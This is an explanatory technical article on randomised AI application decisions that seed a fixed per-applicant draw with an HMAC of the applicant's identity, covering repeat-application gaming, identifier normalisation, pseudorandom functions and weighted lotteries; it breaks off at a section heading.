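# Fixed random draws per applicant: seeding AI decisions with a keyed hash of identity

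## Why a randomised decision needs a draw that stays fixed

A fixed random draw per applicant lets an institution decide applications partly by chance without rewarding people who apply repeatedly. The institution computes a number between 0 and 1 from the applicant's identity and compares it with the chance of approval that the application merits. The same person gets the same number on every attempt. The method suits decisions with only two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a benefit, and it matters most where competent people would disagree. No published AI system appears to work this way, though the method's parts are familiar.

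### Decisions on which competent people disagree

Suppose that 100 careful loan officers read the same application and 30 of them would approve it. The applicant has a good salary but a thin credit history, and the officers weigh the two differently. If 1,000 such people apply and each goes to one officer at random, the officers will approve about 300. An AI system that always gives its most likely answer would refuse all 1,000. A system that approves each of them with probability 0.3 would approve about 300.

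Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, called the second behaviour distributional pluralism: for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give any particular response as a chosen population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $g$ the group of people whose judgments set the target, and $M$ and $H$ stand for model and humans. In the loan example $y$ is "approve", $g$ is the population of officers from which the 100 come, and the right-hand side is about 0.3. It is only an estimate. With 100 officers, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way.

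Sorensen and colleagues also describe models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, and models that adopt whichever perspective the user names. Neither helps a loan applicant much. An explanation that reasonable officers differ still leaves the applicant without a decision, and if the model is instructed to decide like a lenient officer, whoever writes the instruction makes the choice. When the answer has to be yes or no, the model can reflect disagreement among officers only through how often the answer is yes.

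Whether it ought to show there is open to dispute. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that a model which matches a population's frequencies will reproduce its harmful opinions too, in proportion. The choice of population also does a lot of work. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), physicians granted disability support less often than psychologists did, although the two professions assessed the same people's functioning similarly. The sample was small, but a system calibrated to physicians would plainly have a different acceptance probability from one calibrated to psychologists. (A separate argument for randomising, that scarce goods should go partly by lot, does not need experts to disagree at all.)

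### How little models vary

Language models do not reproduce the spread of human choices on their own. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers built 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions, for example whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to a frightened team. Ten people chose an action in each dilemma. The researchers sampled 20 answers per dilemma from each of 25 models and told the models to commit to one action. They left the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, at the value that keeps the model's own probabilities unchanged.

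Where the ten people split about evenly, the more common answer made up over 91% of a single model's 20 answers on average. Pooling one answer from each of ten models from different families still gave agreement above 83%, so an institution could not restore the range of human answers by rotating among suppliers. The questions were personal dilemmas rather than applications, and ten annotators give a rough measure of how divided people are. Taubenfeld and colleagues present the comparison as a diagnosis and do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population.

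*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in professional judgment. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading rules were open to interpretation, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models fell in or near the majority reading, and only one came close to the minority reading.

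Raising the temperature does not reliably help. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), simulated sellers set a minimum price in 60 rounds of an auction. The standard deviation of those prices was about 23 for people and between 7.6 and 11.7 for three models (GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet), whose behaviour stayed consistent across temperatures from 0 to 1. Those models are old now, but *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended tasks. Every tested configuration covered less of the human range than a matched sample of people did, and higher temperatures widened the coverage but also pushed some answers outside the human range.

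*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people sort texts into categories. Different models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided the human coders. Models' answers therefore hold some information about where people disagree, even if the models vary too little.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowness to post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training, which often reduces a range of possible answers to a single dominant one. Its remedy is to train the model to list several answers at once, ideally with a confidence estimate for each. Few others have tried to match a model's output to a distribution of human responses, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026).

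All this makes the model's own sampling a poor source of randomness for a designer who wants 30 approvals in 100. It is safer to split the decision into two steps. The system first outputs an acceptance probability, $p$. A separate step then generates a random number, the draw $u$, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if $u$ is below $p$. When $p$ is 0.3, this gives a yes about 30% of the time.

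### What repetition does to a fresh draw

The obvious way to get $u$ is to generate a new one each time an application arrives. That works as long as everyone applies once. An applicant with acceptance probability $p$ fails on a single attempt with probability $1-p$. If each attempt gets an independent draw and the application stays the same, $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one yes is

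$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the chance rises from 0.3 on one attempt to 0.83 after five. The table gives this chance for a weak, a middling and a fairly strong application.

| Acceptance probability | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

If every attempt gets a fresh draw, an applicant with a 0.3 chance of approval who tries up to three times is more likely to be approved than an applicant with a 0.6 chance who tries once. Persistence then matters more than merit, and it takes little more than knowing that the system is random and having the time to exploit it. Repeated attempts also reduce the spread of outcomes among applicants with the same chance. If 1,000 applicants at 0.3 each try up to five times, the system approves about 830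 of them instead of 300. With unlimited attempts it approves nearly 1,000, whereas a model that always gives its most likely answer approves none.

Computer scientists ran into this problem with randomised classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes partly by chance. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) note that training under constraints, such as fairness between groups, often produces these classifiers. Their example is a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If the filter decides afresh for each copy of a message, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through. By the formula, 299 copies give a 95% chance that at least one does.

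The same thing can happen at a bank. An appendix to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a lending rule with two credit-score thresholds. The bank approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and flips a coin for those in between to even out error rates between demographic groups. An applicant in the middle band asks the bank to run the model again until it approves. If the bank allows this, only the lower threshold has any effect, and the bank generally loses the equal error rates.

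Repeat applications are common enough for this to matter. On the lending platform studied in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), 38% of 139,454 borrowers applied more than once over 33 months, averaging 4.2 applications each. Some of them had received a loan and come back for another, so the 38% is not the share who reapplied after a refusal. Still, an applicant given four independent draws, each with a 0.3 chance of approval, would have a 0.76 chance of being approved at least once.

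Applicants can also improve their chances by trying several human officers. An applicant who visits five of the 100 officers, picked at random, has about a 0.84 chance of meeting at least one who approves. But each visit takes time, and the fifth officer may well see the four earlier refusals on file. An automated system that answers in seconds removes most of these obstacles. The institution could restore some of them with fees, waiting periods or a cap on attempts, but these also burden people who reapply for a good reason, such as a new job.

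Removing the randomness altogether would also stop the repetition. The usual method is thresholding, which gives a yes whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Cotter and colleagues describe a classifier with a probability of 0.51 for every input. Thresholding makes its output always yes, whereas the original output was no 49% of the time. Thresholding would again refuse all the loan applicants at 0.3.

### A draw computed from the applicant

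The institution needs a random draw that varies between applicants but stays fixed for each one. It can get this by computing the draw from the applicant's identity, so that someone who applies again with the same case gets the same answer.

Each person needs a separate draw. A single draw shared by everybody would also make it pointless to repeat the decision, and Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) show in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that such a shared threshold is very good at treating similar cases alike. But it can push the total number of approvals far from the expected number, because the 1,000 applicants at 0.3 all get a yes or all get a no.

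Most random numbers in ordinary software come from a formula that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a stream of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same stream. Programs usually take the seed from something that keeps changing, such as the clock, so each run produces different numbers. If the seed comes from the applicant's identity instead, the first number in the stream is the same whenever that person applies.

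A *hash function* does this job by turning a text of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. The system hashes the *applicant identifier*, a text that stands for one person, such as a passport number with its issuing country. It then reads the resulting string as a whole number and divides it by the number of possible strings to get that person's draw, a number between 0 and 1.

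Hash functions are public, so anyone who knew the method could compute the draw for any passport number. A person with two passports could check which one gave the better draw before applying, and a broker could search a list of clients for those with low draws. To prevent this, the institution mixes in a *secret key*, which is a long random value. Nobody without the key can predict a draw from an identifier. The combination is called a keyed hash, and HMAC is a standard way to build one.

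Suppose an applicant's draw is 0.62. If her acceptance probability is 0.3, the system rejects her however many times she applies. If she then pays off a debt and her acceptance probability rises to 0.7, the system accepts her, because 0.62 is below 0.7. She can change the result by improving her case, but not by reapplying with the same one. Of the 1,000 applicants with an acceptance probability of 0.3, about 300 have draws below 0.3, and the system approves only those applicants, however often the others reapply.

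Cotter and colleagues report that practitioners already regarded hashing as an obvious way to make a random classifier repeatable, and their paper provides a performance guarantee for it. They hash the features of the input, which for a spam filter means the message. Hashing the identity of the sender or applicant instead makes the scheme vulnerable in different ways.

Fixed draws have four weak points. If the hash includes any of the application's text, an applicant can get a new draw by changing a comma. Someone who can apply under several identifiers gets several draws and can use the best one. If a draw counts only for one lender or one month, people have a reason to go elsewhere or wait, but making it permanent and universal can shut an unlucky person out for life. Anyone who obtains the secret key can compute everyone's draw in advance, and replacing the key gives every refused applicant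 a new chance.

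## From identifier to draw: computing the keyed hash

To compute a draw, the system converts the applicant identifier to a standard form, packs it into a message, runs the message and the secret key through HMAC, and turns the start of the output into a fraction. HMAC is the easiest part to get right because every major programming language has a well-tested library for it. Mistakes are more likely in handling the identifier, where a stray space can give an applicant a second draw.

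### Preparing the identifier

A hash function works on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, so "AB123456", "ab123456" and "AB 123456" produce three unrelated draws. An applicant with an acceptance probability of 0.3 who can apply under five spellings of one passport number again has a 0.83 chance of being accepted at least once.

Some variants look identical on the screen because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has more than one way to write the same thing. An é can be a single character or an e followed by an accent, and digits exist in an ordinary width and in a wide form that Japanese keyboards can produce. Converting the text to NFKC, one of Unicode's *normal forms*, removes both differences, but it does not turn the Cyrillic letter А into the Latin A or remove invisible characters such as the zero-width space. For an identifier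 that consists of letters and digits, the system can convert the text to NFKC, change it to capitals, delete spaces and hyphens, and then refuse anything that still contains a character other than A to Z or 0 to 9. Reading the number from the machine-readable lines of the passport avoids most of these problems, because those lines use only capitals, digits and a filler character.

Leading zeros also need a rule, since spreadsheets tend to delete them. The identifier has to include the issuing country because two countries can issue the same number. Different offices may write the same country as "UK", "GB" or "GBR", so the system should translate all of them into one code.

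If the system normalises too much, for example by treating the letter O and the digit 0 as the same character, a few pairs of strangers will share a draw. Each of them still has the right chance of approval, and this is a smaller fault than giving one person two draws. Normalising doesn't help when the identifier itself changes, for example when someone renews a passport and gets a new number.

The system then joins the fields into one message, putting the length of each field in front of it. Country GBR and number 123456789 become 3, GBR, 9, 123456789, and no other pair of fields gives that message. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same text as "a" followed by "bc". A separator such as a comma also works if it can never occur inside a field. The message also contains a *context label*, which names the institution, programme and round for which the draw counts.

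### HMAC and the conversion to a fraction

Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define the keyed hash as two passes of an ordinary hash function $H$:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,m) = H\big((K \oplus \mathrm{opad}) \,\|\, H((K \oplus \mathrm{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the key, $m$ the message, and $\|$ joins two strings. The sign $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. With SHA-256 as the hash function, the steps are:

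1. Add zero bytes to the end of the key until it is 64 bytes long, the size of the blocks in which SHA-256 processes its input.
2. Combine the padded key by exclusive-or with ipad, which is the byte 36 (in base 16) repeated 64 times.
3. Put the message after the result and hash the whole.
4. Combine the padded key with opad, the byte 5c repeated 64 times.
5. Put the hash from step 3 after that and hash again. The output has 32 bytes.

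The second, outer pass stops anyone from computing the hash of an extended message without the key. A single hash of the key followed by the message also depends on the key, but it doesn't prevent this, because SHA-256 outputs its internal state after the last block. Anyone who has seen the full hash can carry on from that state and compute the hash of a longer message that starts with the first one.

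Krawczyk and colleagues say the key should be chosen at random and strongly discourage keys shorter than the hash output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. A short key would defeat the purpose of keying the hash, because an applicant who learned her own draw could try every possible key until one reproduced it. If the key were four upper- or lowercase letters, she could test all 7.3 million or so possibilities within minutes.

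The last step reads the first 8 bytes of the output, or 64 bits, as a whole number $n$ between 0 and $2^{64}-1$, and divides:

$$u = \frac{n}{2^{64}}$$

In pseudocode, the whole computation is:

```
function draw(key, label, country, number):
    message = field(label)
            + field(country_code(country))
            + field(canonical(number))
    digest  = HMAC_SHA256(key, message)      # 32 bytes
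    n       = first 8 bytes of digest,
              read as an integer, largest byte first
    return n / 2^64

function canonical(text):
    text = uppercase(unicode_NFKC(text))
    text = text without spaces and hyphens
    if text is empty or has a character outside A-Z and 0-9:
        stop with an error
    return text

function field(text):
    bytes = text as UTF-8
    return (length of bytes, as a 4-byte integer) + bytes
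```

The function `country_code` looks up one agreed code for each country and refuses anything it does not recognise.

A programmer can check the two final steps against published values. *Identifiers and Test Vectors for HMAC-SHA-224 ...* (Nystrom, 2005) lists keys and messages with their expected outputs, which three independent implementations have confirmed. One entry has the key "Jefe" and the message "what do ya want for nothing?". The table shows the draws computed from this entry and one other. The messages go into HMAC without normalisation or length prefixes.

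| Message | Key | First 64 bits of the output, in base 16 | As an integer | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what do ya want for nothing? | "Jefe" | 5bdcc146bf60754e | 6,619,378,061,930,427,726 | 0.358837 |
| Hi There | the byte 0b, 20 times | b0344c61d8db3853 | 12,696,857,232,598,054,995 | 0.688298 |

Nystrom also gives the outputs for other hash functions. With SHA-512 in place of SHA-256, the key "Jefe" and the same message give a draw of about 0.087 instead of 0.359, so an applicant with an acceptance probability of 0.3 would go from rejected to accepted. Krawczyk and colleagues designed HMAC so that users could easily replace the hash function if it proved weak, which is an advantage for most purposes. Here, however, any change to the hash function, the normalisation rules or the order of the fields gives every affected applicant a new draw, so the institution has to settle these details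 before the first application arrives and keep them fixed.

Using only 64 of the 256 bits goes against the same document's recommendation to keep at least half of the output and never fewer than 80 bits. That recommendation is for message authentication, where an attacker who guesses the whole output can pass off a forged message as genuine. Here, nobody gains anything by submitting a guess at a draw. The draw only needs a fine enough fraction, and with $2^{64}$ possible values the chance that $u$ falls below $p$ differs from $p$ by less than $10^{-19}$.

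Standard floating-point numbers hold 53 significant bits, so the largest values of $n$ round up to a draw of exactly 1. An applicant with an acceptance probability of 1 would then be rejected, though the odds of such a draw are about one in $10^{16}$. Reading 53 bits instead of 64 and dividing by $2^{53}$ avoids the problem.

### Why the result counts as random

Once the institution has chosen the key, this computation is deterministic. The claim that the draws behave like random numbers depends on the idea of a *pseudorandom function*, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined using a test in *How to Construct Random Functions*.

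A truly random function amounts to a table with an independent random number beside every possible identifier. With 64-bit draws, the table would take up 8 gigabytes for nine-digit identifiers and about 800 terabytes for identifiers of nine letters or digits. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short key and a quick computation. Oregon State University's *Pseudorandom Functions*, a textbook chapter, describes this as random access to a very long string that looks random.

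In the test, a tester faces a sealed box. The box contains either the keyed function $F_K$, with a key $K$ chosen at random, or a truly random function $R$. The tester may submit any inputs, see the outputs, and choose further inputs in the light of what came back. At the end the tester outputs 1 or 0 as a verdict on what the box contains. The quantity of interest is how much the contents of the box affect the verdict:

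$$\left|\Pr[T^{F_K} = 1] - \Pr[T^{R} = 1]\right|$$

where $T^{F_K}$ is the verdict of tester $T$ when the box holds the keyed function, and $T^{R}$ the verdict when it holds the random one. The keyed function is pseudorandom if this difference is negligible for every tester that runs in a feasible time. In the formal definition, feasible means a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length $k$, and negligible means that for any polynomial $Q$ the difference is below $1/Q(k)$ once $k$ is large enough.

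Under this definition, a pseudorandom function gives an institution the draws it wants, which are uniform and independent for all practical purposes. If more than 30% of draws came out below 0.3, a tester could tell the keyed function from a random one by submitting many identifiers and counting the low draws. If people with consecutive passport numbers tended to get similar draws, a tester could detect that by submitting consecutive numbers. Neither test works if the function is pseudorandom, because no test that a computer could run in a reasonable time can tell it from a random one. Of 1,000 applicants with an acceptance probability of 0.3, the system will therefore approve between about 272 and 328 about 95% of the time, as it would with truly random draws.

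A separate test checks whether the function is unpredictable. The attacker obtains the function's values for many inputs of his choice, then names a new input. He is given the true value for that input and a random number, in random order, and must identify which is which. Goldreich and colleagues prove that nobody can do noticeably better than guessing if and only if the function passes every feasible test of the first kind. A broker who has learned the draws of 10,000 clients therefore knows nothing useful about the next client's draw, and could not tell it from a random number if shown both.

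All this assumes that the institution picks the key at random and before it knows how anyone's draw will turn out. An official who tries a hundred keys and keeps the one that favours a friend has not chosen at random, even though each key alone would pass the test.

HMAC is only assumed to be pseudorandom. Goldreich and colleagues show how to build a pseudorandom function from any *one-way function*, meaning one that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Their construction uses a generator that stretches a random string into one twice as long. Starting from the key, the system applies the generator and keeps the left or right half of the result, depending on the first bit of the input. It then does the same to that half using the second bit, and so on through the last bit. A nine-digit number takes 30 bits, so it needs 30 rounds. They prove that anyone who could tell the final values from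 random ones could also tell the generator's output from random bits.

Practitioners use HMAC because it is fast and widely available, but its guarantees depend on more specific assumptions. Krawczyk and colleagues assume that it is infeasible to find two messages with the same hash when the computation starts from a secret random value. They also assume that the *compression function*, the inner routine that processes one block at a time, is hard to forge for single blocks. These assumptions suit message authentication, where an attacker has to produce a complete output. A draw needs pseudorandom output, because an applicant would benefit from knowing just whether the number lies below 0.3. Mihir Bellare, one of HMAC's designers, proved in 2006 that HMAC is pseudorandom if the compression function is, under a further condition that arises because both passes use the same key. Nobody has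 proved that the compression function of SHA-256 meets these conditions, but cryptographers trust it because more than two decades of attempts to break it have failed.

### Why a hash without a key fails

Besides letting applicants compute their draws in advance, a hash without a key can expose who they are. A hash is hard to reverse only when its input is hard to guess. Nine-digit identifiers have only a billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the match.

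In a well-known example from 2014, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. To protect the drivers, it had replaced each licence number and taxi number with its hash under MD5, an older hash function. Each driver had the same code in every record, which is useful for analysis and is also what a fixed draw needs.

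Someone noticed that one driver appeared to be doing an implausible amount of business. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character 0. This showed that the entry was a data error and that the Commission had hashed the bare numbers. Licence numbers had six or seven digits and taxi numbers followed a few fixed patterns, so he counted only about 22 million possibilities. He hashed them all in less than two minutes, then used about ten rented computers to restore the original numbers in the whole dataset within an hour. Public lists linked the licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could have worked out who drove each trip and roughly what each driver earned.

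Hashing a billion identifiers would take about an hour and a half at the speed of that first calculation, and computers are now much faster. An institution that published each draw alongside its decision, so that outsiders could check the draws, would in effect reveal the names of everyone it had refused.

Schneier on Security's *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (2014) attributes the failure to a missing *salt*, a long random string that the Commission should have attached to each number before hashing. A reader commented that with so few possible plates, a salt would only have slowed the attack. Both can be right, depending on whether the attacker knows the salt. Websites usually store the salt next to the password hash, so a thief who takes one gets the other too. An attacker who knows the salt can attach it to every candidate and hash them all again. If the salt stays secret,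 the attacker can't do this, but then the salt works as a key, and HMAC is the better-studied way to use a key.

### Storing a random number instead

Pandurangan suggested two ways the Commission could have protected the data. It could have encrypted every number under a secret key, or it could have assigned each driver and taxi one truly random number and used it throughout. The second method also works for applications. The system generates a random draw when a person first applies, saves it beside the identifier, and looks it up when the person applies again.

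Storing a random draw for each applicant in a table is simpler to explain than a keyed hash, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about SHA-256. Ten million identifiers and their draws fit easily on a phone. Goldreich and colleagues listed storing only the key, instead of a growing list of past questions and answers, as an advantage of pseudorandom functions, but memory was expensive in 1986.

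Their other argument holds up better today. Computers that share a key will compute the same output for the same input without exchanging further messages. A stored table, by contrast, has to be identical on every server at all times. If two applications from one person reach two servers within the same second, and neither server finds a saved draw, each will generate its own. A central database that accepts only the first entry solves this, but the service then stops whenever the database does. Restoring a backup from the previous night erases the draws of everyone who first applied that day, which gives those who were refused another chance.

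Stored draws also cause a problem if refused applicants can have their records erased, as privacy law sometimes allows. An applicant whose draw has been erased gets a new one when they apply again. To prevent this, the institution would have to keep the identifier and draw of people who had asked it to erase their records. With a keyed hash, it can delete the entire file and still compute the same draw if the person reapplies.

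Draws are also easier to audit when the system computes them. An auditor looking at a stored 0.04 cannot tell whether it came from a fair generator or from a clerk who edited the entry to help a cousin. If the system computed the draws, an auditor with the key can recompute each one and find any that do not match. This catches changes to individual draws, but not changes a clerk makes to the identifier before the computation.

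The table is clearly safer against theft. A stolen table reveals only the draws of people who have already applied, because nobody else has a draw yet, whereas a stolen key reveals the draw of everyone who might ever apply under it. Some of those people would then know to wait or to try elsewhere.

A table of random numbers is probably the better choice for a single office that has one reliable database and must keep its records anyway. The keyed hash makes more sense for a system that runs on many servers or must delete its applicants' records.

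### Where similar methods are already in use

Websites routinely compute fixed random assignments for A/B tests. A company shows some users one version of a page and the rest another, then compares how the two groups behave. A returning user should see the same version as before. *Randomization in Online Experiments* (Golyaev, 2018) reports that much of this testing relies on hashes of user identifiers instead of a random number generator.

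Mojito's *How to use hash functions for split test assignment*, the guide to one such testing tool, gives a worked example. It joins the user number 1234567 to the test name ex3, hashes the result with MD5, and reads the first eight base-16 digits, 404c9f9d, as the integer 1,078,763,421. Dividing by the largest number that eight digits can hold gives 0.251. The test includes half of all users, so this user is included. The next eight digits give 0.151, and because only the lowest 10% see the old page, this user sees the new one. The guide lists several advantages: users get the same version on their phone and laptop, the company can work out afterwards which version somebody was due to see even without a record, and it can try out an assignment on last month's users before a test begins.

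The tool's arithmetic is almost the same as for a fixed draw, but it uses no secret key. The test name acts as a salt, and anyone who knows it can compute the assignment. That does little harm when the outcome is the colour of a button, because hardly anyone would change accounts to get a different one. The tool also joins its two fields without marking their lengths, so user 1234567 in test ex3 and user 123456 in test 7ex3 would get the same numbers. Sensible test names avoid this clash, but an institution deciding on loans should not have to rely on them.

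Golyaev tested hash-based assignment on two large industry datasets and found that MD5 gave good results and SHA-512 less impressive ones. This is surprising because MD5 is by far the weaker function. Visible unevenness in SHA-512 would be a major discovery in cryptography, so chance or a fault in converting the hash to a group number seems a likelier cause. The finding is still a good reason to test the finished program rather than rely on the hash function alone. An institution can compute draws for 100,000 old identifiers and sort them into ten equal intervals. Each interval should contain about 10,000 draws, and a count that differs by more than 300 would suggest a bug.

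An example from Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, is closer to a decision on an application. Fastly's *randombool_seeded* describes a function that returns true with a chosen probability and always gives the same answer for the same seed. In the example, the program computes the HMAC-SHA-256 of a token from the visitor's request under a secret key and uses the first ten characters of the result as the seed. It then calls the function with a probability of 5 in 100 and marks the visitor as allowed or not allowed. Fastly also lists the function as a component of a waiting room that holds back new visitors, without storing anything about them, when a site is overloaded.

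This is a keyed, repeatable yes or no at a set probability, but the probability is the same for every visitor. The draw is also tied to a token rather than a person, so someone who can get a new token can get a new draw.

Fastly warns that the function does not produce secure random numbers and should not be used for cryptography. The HMAC in the example is sound, but it only seeds a second, weaker generator, whose output determines the final choice. A strong seed does not guarantee that the generator's outputs for different seeds are unrelated. This hardly matters for admission to a busy website. A system that decides on loans or visas can leave out the second generator, because the HMAC output divided by $2^{64}$ is already the random number it needs.

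## From draw to decision: comparing the draw with the model's probability

Once it has computed the draw $u$, the system compares it with the acceptance probability $p$. It accepts the applicant if

$$u < p$$

and refuses otherwise. An application with a $p$ of 0 never succeeds, because no draw lies below 0, and one with a $p$ of 1 always does. The comparison is simple enough to check by hand. Its weak spot is $p$, because a model that scores the same application differently on each run gives people a reason to apply repeatedly again.

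### What the rule guarantees

Suppose $N$ people apply with acceptance probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the system accepts person $i$ and 0 if it refuses. A draw that is uniform between 0 and 1 falls below $p_i$ with probability $p_i$, so the expected value of $A_i$ is $p_i$. Expected values add up, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

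The expected share of acceptances therefore equals the average acceptance probability, even if all applicants share one draw. Independent draws keep the actual share close to the expected one. With independent draws, the variance of the share is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)/N^2$, which is at most $1/(4N)$, so with 1,000 applicants the standard deviation is at most 1.6 percentage points. If 500 of them have a $p$ of 0.1 and the other 500 have a $p$ of 0.5, the system accepts 300 on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 applicants.

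The proof assumes that a person's draw doesn't affect whether that person is counted. People who reapply after a refusal violate this assumption, because their draws are all at or above their old $p$. Someone refused at $p = 0.3$ has a draw between 0.3 and 1. If her $p$ rises to 0.7, her chance of acceptance is $(0.7-0.3)/(1-0.3)$, or about 0.57, rather than 0.7. An institution that looks only at reapplications will therefore see fewer acceptances than it would expect from the probabilities, even though the program works correctly.

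One person's outcome is fixed for as long as $p$ stays the same. If $p$ changes between attempts, at least one attempt succeeds exactly when the draw lies below the highest value that $p$ reaches. For acceptance probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(n)}$ that do not depend on the draw, the chance of at least one yes is

$$\max\left(p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(n)}\right),$$

whereas fresh draws at a constant $p$ give $1-(1-p)^n$. The applicant gains only from her best application, however many others she submits.

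When an applicant's draw $u$ is fixed, raising $p$ can never turn a yes into a no, because if $u < p$ and the new probability $p' \ge p$, then $u < p'$. With a fresh draw for each assessment, someone accepted at $p = 0.3$ and reassessed at 0.7 after paying off a debt would still have a 0.3 chance of being refused.

This guarantee covers only one person whose application improves, so the system can still refuse a stronger applicant and accept a weaker one. If their values of $p$ are 0.6 and 0.3, this happens with probability $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. The stronger applicant may find this hard to accept. Using a single draw for everyone would prevent such reversals, but would also give all applicants with the same $p$ the same answer.

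### More than two answers

A bank may want to offer a smaller loan as well as a full one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the full loan, 0.25 to the smaller loan and 0.45 to a refusal. The system adds these up in that order, which gives running totals of 0.3, 0.55 and 1, and chooses the first option whose total exceeds the draw. An applicant with a draw of 0.4 gets the smaller loan. Each option covers a part of the interval from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, so the draw selects it with that probability.

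The outcomes have to stay in the same order for every attempt. If the order were reversed, an applicant with a draw of 0.2 would go from a full loan to a refusal even though the probabilities had not changed.

If the options are listed from best to worst, a stronger application cannot produce a worse result. "Stronger" here means that every running total is at least as large as before, so the first total that exceeds the draw comes at the same place in the list or earlier.

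Options without a natural ranking are harder to handle. Suppose an agency assigns people to training centres A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The boundaries between the centres move from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.4. People with draws between 0.1 and 0.2 move from A to B, and those with draws between 0.4 and 0.5 move from B to C. A fifth of all people change centres, although moving a tenth of all people from A to C would have been enough.

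### A fixed number of places

The threshold rule controls the number of acceptances only on average. A programme with exactly 300 places needs a ranking. The institution gives each applicant a weight $w_i$, where twice the weight means twice the chance of being first, computes

$$s_i = u_i^{1/w_i},$$

and takes the $k$ applicants with the highest values. A weight can stand for anything the institution wants to favour, such as the offered wage in the American H-1B visa selection.

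To see why this works, note that $s_i$ is at most $x$ exactly when $u_i$ is at most $x^{w_i}$, which has probability $x^{w_i}$. The density of $s_i$ at $x$ is therefore $w_i x^{w_i-1}$. With $W$ as the sum of all weights, everybody else lies below $x$ with probability $x^{W-w_i}$. The chance that applicant $i$ comes first is

$$\int_0^1 w_i\,x^{w_i-1}\,x^{W-w_i}\,dx = \frac{w_i}{W}.$$

Once the winner has left the pool, the same calculation applies to those who remain. The procedure is therefore weighted sampling without replacement: names are drawn one at a time, each with probability proportional to its weight, and none are put back.

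| Applicant | Weight | Draw | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

With two places, C and A get in. A's draw is only slightly better than B's, but A's larger weight puts her well ahead. Higher draws are better in this ranking, unlike under the threshold rule. An institution that uses both rules can replace $u$ with $1-u$ in the ranking, so that low draws are better under both.

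Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, analyse an equivalent rule. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, to each candidate's estimated value and takes the $k$ highest totals. Taking logarithms twice turns $u^{1/w}$ into this sum, with a weight of $w = \exp(\text{value}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how much chance matters. Their proof uses the fact that, for fixed noise, a higher value never lowers a candidate's own rank, so a better application can't lose them a place, just as under the threshold rule. But the same draw and weight may win a place in a weak field and miss it in a strong one, so the institution should rank everyone once, after the round closes.

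Acceptance probabilities are not generally proportional to weights. If three people with weights 2, 1 and 1 compete for two places, the first gets in with probability 0.83 and each of the others with probability 0.58, a ratio of 1.4 rather than 2. Goldberg and colleagues mention systematic sampling for cases where the probabilities must be exact. This method lays all the acceptance probabilities end to end on a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and takes the person at that point and at every whole unit after it. Everyone gets exactly the intended chance, but a single random number decides for the whole pool, and one late applicant near the front of the list shifts everyone after them, so a person's result no longer depends on a draw of their own.

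The ranking formula can also reduce how many people move between training centres when the probabilities change. The agency can add the centre's name to the hashed text, so that each person gets a separate draw for each centre, and send the person to the centre with the highest $u^{1/w}$. In the example, about 13% of people would move instead of 20%.

### Why the seed should not go to the language model

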